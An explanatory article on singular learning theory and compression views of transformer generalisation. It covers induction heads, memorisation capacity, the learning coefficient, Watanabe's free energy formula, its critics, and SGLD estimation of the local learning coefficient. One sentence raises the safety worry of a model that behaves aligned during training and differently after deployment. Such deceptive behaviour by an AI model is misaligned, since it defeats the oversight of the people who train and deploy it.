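# Singular learning theory and compression as explanations of what transformers learn

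## What a transformer is trained to do, and three meanings of generalisation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, but nobody can tell what the network has learned just by reading those numbers. Researchers use two bodies of theory to study what it has learned. Singular learning theory studies the geometry of the loss around the trained weights, and compression theory counts the bits needed to describe the model and its data. Both also include claims about how well the network will do on data it has never seen. Those claims need careful reading because people use "generalises" to mean at least three different things.

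### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and, in most designs, a small ordinary neural network that works on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, averages information from those positions in proportion to the scores, and adds the result to the current vector. After the last layer, a final step converts each vector into probabilities. The weights are the entries of the matrices used in these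 steps.

The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, on that token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Engineers lower it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of text, computes the direction in weight space that reduces the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a small step that way. For large models, they mostly use refinements of this procedure.

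The training loss is the average loss over the training sample. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution the data come from. Nobody can compute it, so researchers estimate it on text they held back from training. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. A small gap does not guarantee a good model, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out about the classical theory of learning in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to every token in the vocabulary has a gap of exactly zero.

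Even a perfect model has a positive loss, since text is partly unpredictable. Write p(x) for the true probability of a stretch of text x, and q(x) for the probability the model gives it. Then

population loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ).

This is the loss on the whole stretch; dividing by its length gives the loss per token. H(p), the entropy, is the part no model can remove. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using q instead of the true distribution p. Because H(p) does not depend on the model, theorists often switch between the loss and the KL divergence, as *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) does in its analysis of SGD. The KL divergence is zero exactly when q matches p on everything p can produce. Every term in the sum has a factor p(x), so text that never occurs under p adds nothing to the sum, whatever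 the model does with it.

### An induction head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism transformers learn for continuing repeated patterns. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the mechanism raises the probability of "sat".

Two attention heads in different layers produce this effect. The first copies the identity of each token into the next position, so the position holding "sat" also carries the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, attends to the earlier position marked as following "cat". That position holds "sat", so the head raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. The mechanism needs two layers, and Olsson and colleagues found it in two-layer attention-only models but never in one-layer ones.

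The rule is the same whatever the tokens are. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where a memorised table of word pairs could not help. They argue that such heads account for most of a transformer's ability to predict better as the context grows. Their evidence is good for small attention-only models, in which disabling the heads greatly reduces this ability, but mostly correlational for large models.

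In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays inside a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and observed that only 3 of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. The setting is simplified, but the result suggests that the number of weights may be a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

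### Why counting weights does not explain success on new data

The classical account of generalisation is based, more or less, on the number of weights. It comes from statistical learning theory, an older field that shares its initials with singular learning theory. Statistical learning theory assigns each class of models a capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is small relative to the sample size, then with high probability every model in the class has a small generalisation gap. For neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights.

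Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged this account with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with random ones. An image network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images with either the true or the random labels. On new images, the network trained on true labels scored 85.75% and the one trained on random labels scored 9.78%, about what guessing gives. Both were trained without the usual measures against overfitting. Training on random labels used the same settings and took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of them.

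The two CIFAR-10 runs use the same network and training procedure. Only the labels differ, so no number computed from the network's size alone can explain why one run generalises and the other does not. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that it is also not enough to suppose that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple subset of the models the network could express. If that subset were simple, the gap between training and test error would have to be small on random labels too. Since errors on new images are unavoidable when labels are random, similar errors would then appear in training, and they did not.

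Transformers can also memorise noise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which can only be memorised, and measured how many bits each model could store. They report about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The constant does not seem to be universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to a different family of small transformers, using random labels, and got a fitted slope of about 0.78 bits per weight.

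Morris and colleagues mention a large language model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which take up about 7 terabytes on disk. If the capacity of 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model can store only about 3.6 gigabytes. So it cannot have reached its low loss by storing the text, whereas the image network had ample room to store its labels. The language model must have found regularities in the text, and the harder questions are which ones and where they stop working.

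### Three claims under one word

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue for roughly this change of question in *Position* (2024). They say that large language models already have low loss on both training and held-out text, and that much of what people want from these models doesn't follow from either.

In its weakest sense, "generalises" means having low population loss, which is the average loss on new data from the training distribution. Nearly all the theorems are about this sense. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to the statistical physics of neural networks, makes the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover distribution shift.

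A stronger claim is that the model has low loss on shifted data, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Population loss does not determine this in general, because the factor p(x) in the KL divergence weights each input by its probability under the training distribution. Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this by training a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, then giving it prompts such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and so never occur in the training distribution. The model could still follow the other rule by finishing with equal numbers of each letter, and it did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds. Two further models, one given extra training on helpful examples and the other on poisoned ones, reached the same minimal test loss but had very different success rates.

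This is a toy language, and in natural text few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. But Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version of the result for small probabilities. In a standard idealised model of text, a predictor can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution in KL divergence and still fail to learn a task from examples in its prompt. They prove that such predictors exist, but not that training ever produces one. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* raises the case that most worries safety researchers, in which a model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one throughout training and differently after deployment.

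Generalisation can also mean success on a named task, such as adding two numbers or repeating a sequence. Failure on such a task can have almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose the answers to addition problems make up one token in 100,000. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 1/1000, and so nearly always fails, has a loss of 6.9 nats on each of those tokens, which adds about 0.00007 nats to the average. Olsson and colleagues measure learning from context by how far the loss falls later in the text, because that is more general than any list of tasks. They concede that the measure does not isolate particular behaviours.

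A model can also succeed at a task when its average loss is high. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the loss is very high the first time through because nothing can predict a random token, but an induction head copies the sequence the second time. So success on a task is not simply a stricter version of low population loss. Every tool described below needs testing against all three claims: low population loss, low loss on shifted data, and success on a named task. Evidence for one should not be counted as evidence for another.

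### Two theories, and the gap between Bayes and gradient descent

Compression theory starts from the fact that a loss in bits is also a code length, so a model that predicts a text well can be used to transmit it in few bits. Adding the bits needed to describe the model gives a total description length. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses this idea to respond to the random-label experiment. He argues that a learner can keep a very flexible class of models if it has a soft preference for compressible ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, which fits simple data with a simple function but can also fit pure noise. On this view, the ability to memorise random labels is harmless as long as the model that training finds has both a low training loss and a small compressed size. Sterkenburg and colleagues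 are unconvinced by appeals to the simplicity of individual models, since a change of encoding can make a short description long. Wilson has a theorem that holds for any encoding fixed before seeing the data, but it does not explain why gradient descent should find models with short descriptions in the chosen encoding.

Singular learning theory builds on Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. When data arrive, it multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that setting assigns to the data, then rescales so that the total is one. This gives the posterior. In a continuous space, any single setting has probability zero, so we compare regions instead. A region's posterior probability depends on its volume as well as on how well its weights fit the data. If two regions fit equally well and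 one has a thousand times the volume, then under a uniform prior it gets a thousand times the posterior probability.

Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory for models in which this volume does not behave as classical Bayesian statistics predicts. The classical theory assumes that different weights give different functions. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that neural networks violate this assumption. With a common type of neuron, doubling the weights going in and halving the weights going out leaves the network's output unchanged. Models like this are called singular, and the freedom to move the weights near a solution without raising the loss is called degeneracy. The doubling symmetry is the same everywhere, but the amount of degeneracy can differ between solutions, and the theory measures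 it with a number called the learning coefficient. A Bayesian learner trades that number off against the loss. With little data, it may settle in a more degenerate region that fits slightly worse, then move to a less degenerate and more accurate one as it gets more data.

But engineers train transformers by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating, which is infeasible to do exactly for networks of this size. Gradient descent follows one path through weight space and stops at one point. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, notes that there is little reason in advance to expect a local search to prefer degenerate solutions.

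Some evidence suggests that SGD and Bayesian learning resemble each other. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between ten thousand and a million copies of a small network for each experiment and counted how often SGD arrived at each function. The frequencies closely matched an approximate Bayesian posterior, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. None of the networks was a transformer, and the tasks were binary classifications. In theoretical work, Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive a long-run distribution for SGD under assumptions that include large batches. It resembles a posterior reweighted to account for which regions SGD can reach. Larsson studies gradient descent with equal noise in every direction and finds that it favours more degenerate solutions. He does not prove that the process converges to the limit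 he describes, and his method requires a smoother loss than many networks have.

For transformers the link remains a conjecture, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes it as one. In the AXRP interview, Murfet likewise says that the step from Bayesian learning to training by SGD has no rigorous justification, so one makes the prediction and then checks it. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians to study which algorithm training selects among the many that fit the data. Meanwhile, researchers use a local version of the theory. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) places a prior centred on the weights that training has reached and studies the posterior near them. This applies Bayesian tools to a network that gradient descent found, but doesn't explain why gradient descent reached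 those weights.

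## The learning coefficient and the free energy formula

Watanabe's theory differs from classical Bayesian statistics on how much of the weight space around a solution fits the data almost as well as the solution itself.

### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different weights always give different probability distributions and every small change in the weights changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. The loss then has a single lowest point and rises from it in every direction, like a bowl. Fitting a straight line to scattered points is a standard example of a regular model. A model that breaks either condition at some weights is singular.

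One of the smallest singular models has two weights, a and b, and predicts the output a·b·x for an input x. Suppose the true output is noise around zero. The best prediction is then zero, and every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 gives it. So the best weights form two crossing lines, and the excess loss (the population loss minus its value at the solution) is proportional to a²b². Similarly, if all the weights leading out of a neuron in a real network are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the output. Unlike the rescaling symmetry, this freedom exists only at some solutions.

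### The volume law

Take a solution w\* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, the number of weights. Levine gives the law for a volume weighted by the prior, and the exponent is the same for any smooth prior that is positive everywhere. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so weights that fit almost as well as the best ones are plentiful.

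The table shows small cases that can be worked out by hand. Every weight lies between −1 and 1, and the last column gives the share of that range where the excess loss is at most 0.0001.

| Excess loss | Weights | Region with excess loss at most ε | λ | m | Share at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | disc of area πε | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁² | 2 | strip of area 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
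| (u + v)² | 2 | diagonal strip of area about 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w⁴ | 1 | interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | cross of area 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The first case is the regular bowl. Its region is a disc of radius √ε, so the area is proportional to ε and the exponent is 1. In the second case, w₂ has no effect, so only the width of the strip shrinks and the exponent is 1/2. The third case is a model that uses only the sum of its two weights. Both weights matter, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, so the exponent is again 1/2. The fourth case has a single best weight, so nothing is redundant, but the loss is so flat near the minimum that the interval shrinks only as the fourth root of ε.

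In the last case, the model a·b·x, the region is the set of points where |w₁w₂| is at most √ε. For a given w₁, w₂ can range up to √ε/|w₁| or 1, whichever is smaller, on either side of zero. Adding up these widths over all w₁ produces the logarithm. The exponent is the same as for a single strip, and the multiplicity is 2 because of the extra volume where the two strips cross.

When the excess loss is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. In the AXRP interview, Murfet gives the example of ten weights and eight squares, for which λ is 4. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats 2λ as a local effective dimension. However, 2λ is not literally a count of directions, since it equals 1/2 when the excess loss is w⁴.

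The learning coefficient λ is at most d/2. Near a minimum of a smooth loss, the excess loss is at most a constant C times the squared distance from the minimum, so every point within a distance √(ε/C) of the minimum has excess loss at most ε. A ball of that radius in d dimensions has volume proportional to ε^(d/2). V(ε) is at least that large, so it cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2) as ε goes to zero. Regular models have λ = d/2, and degeneracy makes λ smaller.

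Researchers more often describe the shape of a minimum with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At the minimum of w⁴, the second derivative is zero, as it would be if the weight had no effect. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2025) points out that the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues ignore degenerate directions, while its rank counts them but does not distinguish a quartic direction from a completely flat one. At the centre of the cross, every entry of the Hessian is zero even though λ is 1/2. The Hessian also depends on the units of the weights. Substituting w = 10v turns a loss of w² into 100v², which multiplies the second derivative by 100 but leaves λ at 1/2.

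### From volume to free energy

With n independent data items, the posterior density at w is proportional to the prior density φ(w) times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the training loss per item. The free energy of a region U is

Fₙ(U) = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over U.

If one region's free energy is 3 nats lower than another's, its posterior probability is e³, or about 20, times as high.

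A rough calculation gives the size of the integral. Weights with an excess loss of 1/n have a likelihood only a factor of e below that of the best weights. Weights with a much larger excess loss contribute almost nothing, because the exponential falls faster than the volume grows. The integral is therefore about exp(−nLₙ(w\*)) times V(1/n), and by the volume law V(1/n) is about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

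Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. This is Watanabe's free energy formula. The hard part of his proof, which the rough calculation skips, is to control the random difference between the training loss and the population loss all along a degenerate set of weights. People usually keep only the first two terms.

For a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, or half of log n for each weight. This is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. In a singular model, each extra weight can add less than half of log n to the free energy, or nothing. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) compares two Bayesian learners that use the same wide network, where one estimates a single set of weights and the other estimates two.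 The learner that estimates fewer weights has neither lower free energy nor lower error.

The formula also gives the Bayes generalisation error, which is a Bayesian learner's expected loss beyond the best achievable. Such a learner predicts the next item by averaging the predictions of all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Its loss on item n + 1 is exactly the increase in free energy when that item arrives. On average, this is the best achievable loss plus λ · (log(n + 1) − log n). The difference of logarithms is about 1/n, so the error is about λ/n. Levine states the theorem for a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. After 100,000 items, a regular model with 1,000 weights, which has λ = 500, should be 0.005 nats above the best loss, while a singular model of the same size with λ = 50 should be 0.0005 nats above it.

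This result concerns population loss, which is measured on test items drawn from the training distribution, so it does not cover shifted data. It also applies to the prediction averaged over settings of the weights, whereas a trained transformer uses a single setting.

### Why the formula predicts sudden changes

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.30 nats and λ = 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.29 and λ = 25. If we ignore the smaller terms, A's free energy minus B's is 0.01n − 20 log n. At n = 1,000 this is about −128, so A has e¹²⁸ times the posterior probability of B even though it fits worse. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only in proportion to log n, so B becomes more probable than A once n exceeds about 19,800.

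The posterior probabilities depend exponentially on this difference, so the posterior shifts quickly from A to B. Near the crossing, each new item changes the difference by about 0.009 nats. A holds nearly all the probability for more than 19,000 items, then B's share rises from about 1% to 99% between roughly 19,300 and 20,300 items. The two solutions stay the same, but the learner's predictions change as nearly all the posterior moves from one to the other. Researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition. In a regular model, the posterior instead narrows around one point as data arrive.

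If the two losses are equal, more data favour the solution with the lower λ because of the log n term. So the formula does not imply that λ always rises or always falls as a learner sees more data. The formula can also mispredict when the learner switches solutions. If the neglected terms favoured A by 10 nats, B would take over about 1,100 items later than predicted. Chance differences between the training losses and the population losses would shift the timing too. In the AXRP interview, Murfet cautions that the lower-order terms could in principle prevent such transitions altogether, even in toy models, so somebody had to look for the transitions.

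### What the formula assumes

The theorem requires independent samples, but tokens in a document depend on one another, and many documents are copies or near-copies. Theorists can count a whole document as one item, which makes n far smaller than the number of tokens. If every item appeared ten times and a learner treated the copies as independent data, it would switch from A to B after about 1,980 distinct items, a tenth as many as it should need. The volume law still holds because it concerns only the shape of the population loss, but we can no longer use n to predict when a transition happens or to calculate the error as λ/n. Hoogland and colleagues had a related problem because their training loss averages over overlapping stretches of the same text. They found that using a loss without the overlap made no significant difference to their estimates of λ.

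The loss must also be analytic, which means that around each point its Taylor series reproduces it exactly. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) requires log(q(x)/p(x|w)) to be analytic, where q is the true distribution and p the model's, and adds mild conditions on the prior and the weight space. Without analyticity, the volume need not follow a power law. The function exp(−1/w²) is smooth, but the region where it is at most ε shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, so no positive λ describes it. Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, describes a non-analytic loss with two weights whose most singular point never comes to dominate. A random walk across it spends more time near that point than near any other single point, but most of its time elsewhere. He notes that networks built from ReLU neurons, whose response has a kink at zero, are not analytic either.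 This objection matters less for transformers, because many recent ones use smooth neurons.

The formula also requires n to go to infinity while the model stays the same size. At any finite n the neglected terms may be larger than λ log n. Skalse adds that classical theory already explains why any reasonable learner generalises with unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks do well with little data. I think that is a fair objection to anyone who offers the limit as a full explanation. But the formula does give the rate at which the error vanishes, and that rate depends on the geometry near the solution as well as on the size of the model.

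The last assumption is that learning is Bayesian. If it fails, λ still describes the loss around a solution, but the theorem no longer predicts which solution training will find or how large the error will be.

### The finite-data objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob, who has published experiments with an estimator of λ, accepts the theorem and grants the Bayesian assumption. But he argues that for a model with very many weights the errors at finite n can be enormous, and that in the worst case the n needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

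In the regular case, the remainder includes half the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues, one for each weight. This term stays bounded as n grows, but it can be proportional to d. For example, if a million weights have eigenvalues that are typically e^(−10), the term contributes about −5 million nats, while the penalty (d/2) log n is 6.9 million nats at n = 1,000,000.

Vaintrob's second point is that the singularity has to be exact. For example, the excess loss w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² is strictly a bowl, with λ = 1, but until n reaches about a million, the second term is too small to notice and the learner behaves as if λ were 1/2. Real networks are full of such small imperfections, so the λ in the theorem may be close to d/2 and of no practical use, while the value that matters at realistic n comes from a singularity that is only approximate.

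Treating every small effect as zero would repair this if small and large effects were clearly separated, but Vaintrob argues that in realistic cases they are not. His example is a network that learns to write a fixed matrix as the product of two others. The network's exact free energy depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of a set of independent directions. The formula applies only if some singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero one. In trained networks, most of the singular values fall off roughly as a power law, with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.4, the 1,000th and 1,001st values differ by 0.04%, so no clear gap separates small values from large ones. Vaintrob reports that the formula then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, though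 he leaves out the calculation.

He also cites a study of networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. He says that a different approximation predicts the free energy correctly there, and that its leading term is irrational, whereas λ must be rational. Cullen and colleagues derived a formula for λ on the same task, using a two-layer network with squaring neurons. For a generic solution on a 97-hour clock, each neuron has 291 weights and adds 145 to λ, compared with 145.5 in a regular model. So the exact symmetry removes only one direction per neuron, which fits Vaintrob's remark that exact symmetries make a small difference. Solutions that leave whole neurons unused can have a much lower λ.

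The best reply is that physicists and applied mathematicians often use expansions like this one successfully at finite sizes without proving that the neglected terms are small. Murfet says much the same in the AXRP interview. Theory alone cannot settle whether the transitions happen in real systems, but he and his colleagues did find them in toy models. Vaintrob concedes that worst-case errors often don't appear in practice, and he admires many of the experiments. He prefers to describe them in thermodynamic terms, without assuming that a singularity explains them.

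The reply defends trying the formula but doesn't show that it works for large transformers. That depends on whether λ log n already outweighs the neglected terms at the sample size where a network starts to predict well. Finding sudden transitions doesn't answer this, since other mechanisms can produce them. Stronger evidence would be measured free energies that grow with n at the rate λ implies. Vaintrob believes that the estimates don't stabilize as the theory requires in the regimes he cares about.

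### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian sampling?

If gradient descent takes small steps, with random noise of the right size added to each, and runs for long enough, the weights it visits approximately follow a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than usual. Ordinary SGD is also noisy, because each batch is a random sample, and Cullen and colleagues rely on this resemblance when they apply Bayesian quantities to SGD. Levine mentions that Khan and Rue derived SGD as an approximation to a general Bayesian update rule. Despite his criticism, Skalse thinks the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling is not a serious problem, because the two behave similarly in experiments. The most direct evidence comes from Mingard and colleagues, who counted how often SGD reached each function, though in small networks that were not transformers.

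Larsson offers a mechanism by which noise could favour degenerate solutions. For example, the loss x₁⁴x₂² is zero on both axes, and away from the origin λ is 1/2 along the x₁-axis and 1/4 along the x₂-axis. If the weights start on the x₁-axis, noise keeps moving them off the valley floor, and the slope of the walls pushes them back. Because the valley widens towards the origin, the slope also pushes them towards the origin, with an average strength of 2 divided by their distance from it. They reach the origin, move onto the x₂-axis and stay there. This part of Larsson's argument is heuristic.

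In Larsson's account, the weights reach only the most degenerate solutions they can get to along a continuous path of zero loss. A Bayesian learner compares every region, however far apart. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, who model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, also have to correct the posterior for which regions SGD can reach. So even the favourable results replace the posterior with something that depends on the starting point. Larsson's method also needs noise of equal strength in every direction, which SGD does not generally have.

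A more basic difference is that n in the free energy formula is the number of data points, while SGD can run for a long time on a fixed dataset. Training longer doesn't change n, so it doesn't change the Bayesian trade-off between A and B. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the learning coefficient to rank solutions that fit equally well, and treat when SGD moves between them as a question about training dynamics.

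Those dynamics can produce sudden changes without a Bayesian trade-off. Levine describes an exact solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for networks that only multiply matrices. Such a network learns the singular values of its target one at a time. Its estimate of a singular value s starts at a small value a₀, stays near zero at first, and then climbs quickly to s. The estimate reaches s/2 at time (τ/2s) · log(s/a₀ − 1), where τ sets the time scale. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, this happens at about time 3.5 for a singular value of 1 and 6.2 for a singular value of 0.5. The training loss falls in steps whose timing depends on the singular values and the starting weights. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some directions and the definition of the local learning coefficient breaks down.

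Chen and colleagues (2023), cited by Hoogland and colleagues, compared Bayesian inference and SGD directly in small autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input. Both made rapid transitions between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated learning coefficient jumped when they did. This is encouraging, but the networks were tiny. For transformers, Hoogland and colleagues treat the Bayesian picture as an analogy and use it to decide where in a training run to look for changes.

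## Estimating the learning coefficient of a trained transformer

To look for such changes, researchers need a value of λ for a network whose loss is too complex to analyse by hand. They estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent in the volume law for the weights around a particular solution w\*. Measuring the volume directly is impractical because, if λ is 500, halving the allowed excess loss divides the volume by 2⁵⁰⁰, and randomly chosen weights would almost never land inside the region. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) instead samples weights near w\* and measures how much higher their loss is on average than the loss at w\*.

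### How an average loss gives λ

Suppose we sample weights near w\* with probability proportional to exp(−nβK), where K is the excess loss and n is the number of data items. This is a tempered posterior, and a β below 1 gives the data less weight than usual. By the volume law, the volume with excess loss at most K grows as K^λ (ignoring the logarithm), so the volume with excess loss close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The sampled excess losses therefore have a density proportional to K^(λ−1) · exp(−nβK). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

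For a loss of w², λ is 1/2 and the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ). For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), half as much, even though the weight moves much further from the minimum.

In practice the population loss is unknown, so the estimator uses the training loss Lₙ:

λ̂(w\*) = nβ · [ average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w\*) ].

Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following a theorem of Watanabe's. At that temperature, the average of n·Lₙ matches the two leading terms of the free energy, n·Lₙ(w\*) + λ log n, apart from a random error. The resulting error in the estimate of λ is roughly √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 2 for λ = 100 and n = 1,000,000. Squaring the sample size would reduce it only by a factor of √2.

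The samples also have to stay near w\*, or they would describe some other solution. The estimator therefore multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−(γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²), where the localisation strength γ sets the penalty for distance from w\*. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate still approaches the LLC for suitable values of γ, but have not proved it.

### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

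Standard sampling methods compute the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is too slow for large datasets. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which needs only a small batch at a time. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (η/2) · [ −nβ · ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w\* − w) ] + noise,

where Lₘ is the average loss on a batch of m items and η is the step size. The noise is Gaussian, with variance η for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the start, and the noise pushes them around. The whole procedure is short:

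1. Compute the loss at the trained weights w\*.
2. Starting from w\*, take SGLD steps on successive batches and record the loss on each batch.
3. Discard the early part of the run, called the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing.
4. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w\*, and multiply by nβ.

Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. To get this speed, researchers give up the guarantee that the samples come from the intended distribution.

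Lau and colleagues tried the method on a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3,355,016 weights, trained on about 5 billion tokens. They ran 20 chains of 200 draws each with γ = 100 and η = 0.001. The estimates were similar across ten training runs, and all were a small fraction of the number of weights. Training one model and estimating its LLC took about half an hour on a single GPU.

They set β to 1/log(100) in this test, although the training data contained far more than 100 items. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists the sample size n as a setting of the estimator, along with β and γ. Only the product nβ appears in the formulas above, and it determines how small a rise in loss the sampler can detect. It also multiplies any error in the losses. With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.0001 nats in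 either loss shifts the estimate by about 7.

### A bowl with three curvatures

The effect of the settings is easiest to see when the loss is a simple bowl. Suppose the excess loss is ½μx² in each of several independent directions, where μ is the curvature in that direction. The sampled distribution is then Gaussian in each direction, with variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the average excess loss is ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

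λ̂ = ½ Σ sμ/(1 + sμ), where s = nβ/γ.

The true contribution is 1/2 for every direction with positive curvature, however small. The table shows each direction's contribution when the curvatures are 100, 1 and 0.01.

| s | μ = 100 | μ = 1 | μ = 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
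| True value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A direction with curvature 1/s contributes half of what it should, and a much flatter one contributes almost nothing. So the estimate is roughly half the number of directions with curvature greater than 1/s. With n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, 1/s is about 0.000014 if γ is 1 and 0.0014 if γ is 100.

If Vaintrob is right about small imperfections, an estimate that ignores very flat directions may be more useful than the exact λ. But here the threshold for ignoring a direction depends on γ, which the researcher chooses, as well as on the amount of data. The estimate also depends on the units of the weights, as the Hessian does. With units ten times as large, the estimate at s = 10 is 1.45 instead of 1.00, although λ has not changed.

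This matters when we read a low estimate as evidence of degeneracy. Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1,863,690 weights on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and found LLC estimates of around 1,000. With their settings of γ = 100 and β = 1/log n, s was about 55. At that s, a regular bowl with a curvature of 0.00002 in every direction would give the same estimate, although its true LLC would be 931,845. Nothing suggests that the real loss has this shape, but we cannot rule it out from the estimate alone.

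The formula also assumes small steps and a long chain. For the same three curvatures with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, so that s = 1,000, the weights diverge in the steepest direction if η is above 0.00004. At a tenth of that step size, the variance in this direction is still 11% too large, and the flattest direction needs about 23,000 steps to reach 63% of its full variance. After 2,000 steps, the estimate is about 1.09 instead of the formula's 1.45. Large steps therefore raise the estimate, short chains lower it, and reducing the step size requires a longer chain.

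Lau and colleagues choose the step size using the acceptance probability from a slower sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical errors. They compute this probability without rejecting any steps and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their guide recommends a larger step when the average is too low, but this looks like a mistake, because larger steps increase the numerical errors. They also advise running the chain until the recorded loss is flat, since a slow upward drift can mean that the learning coefficient is seriously underestimated.

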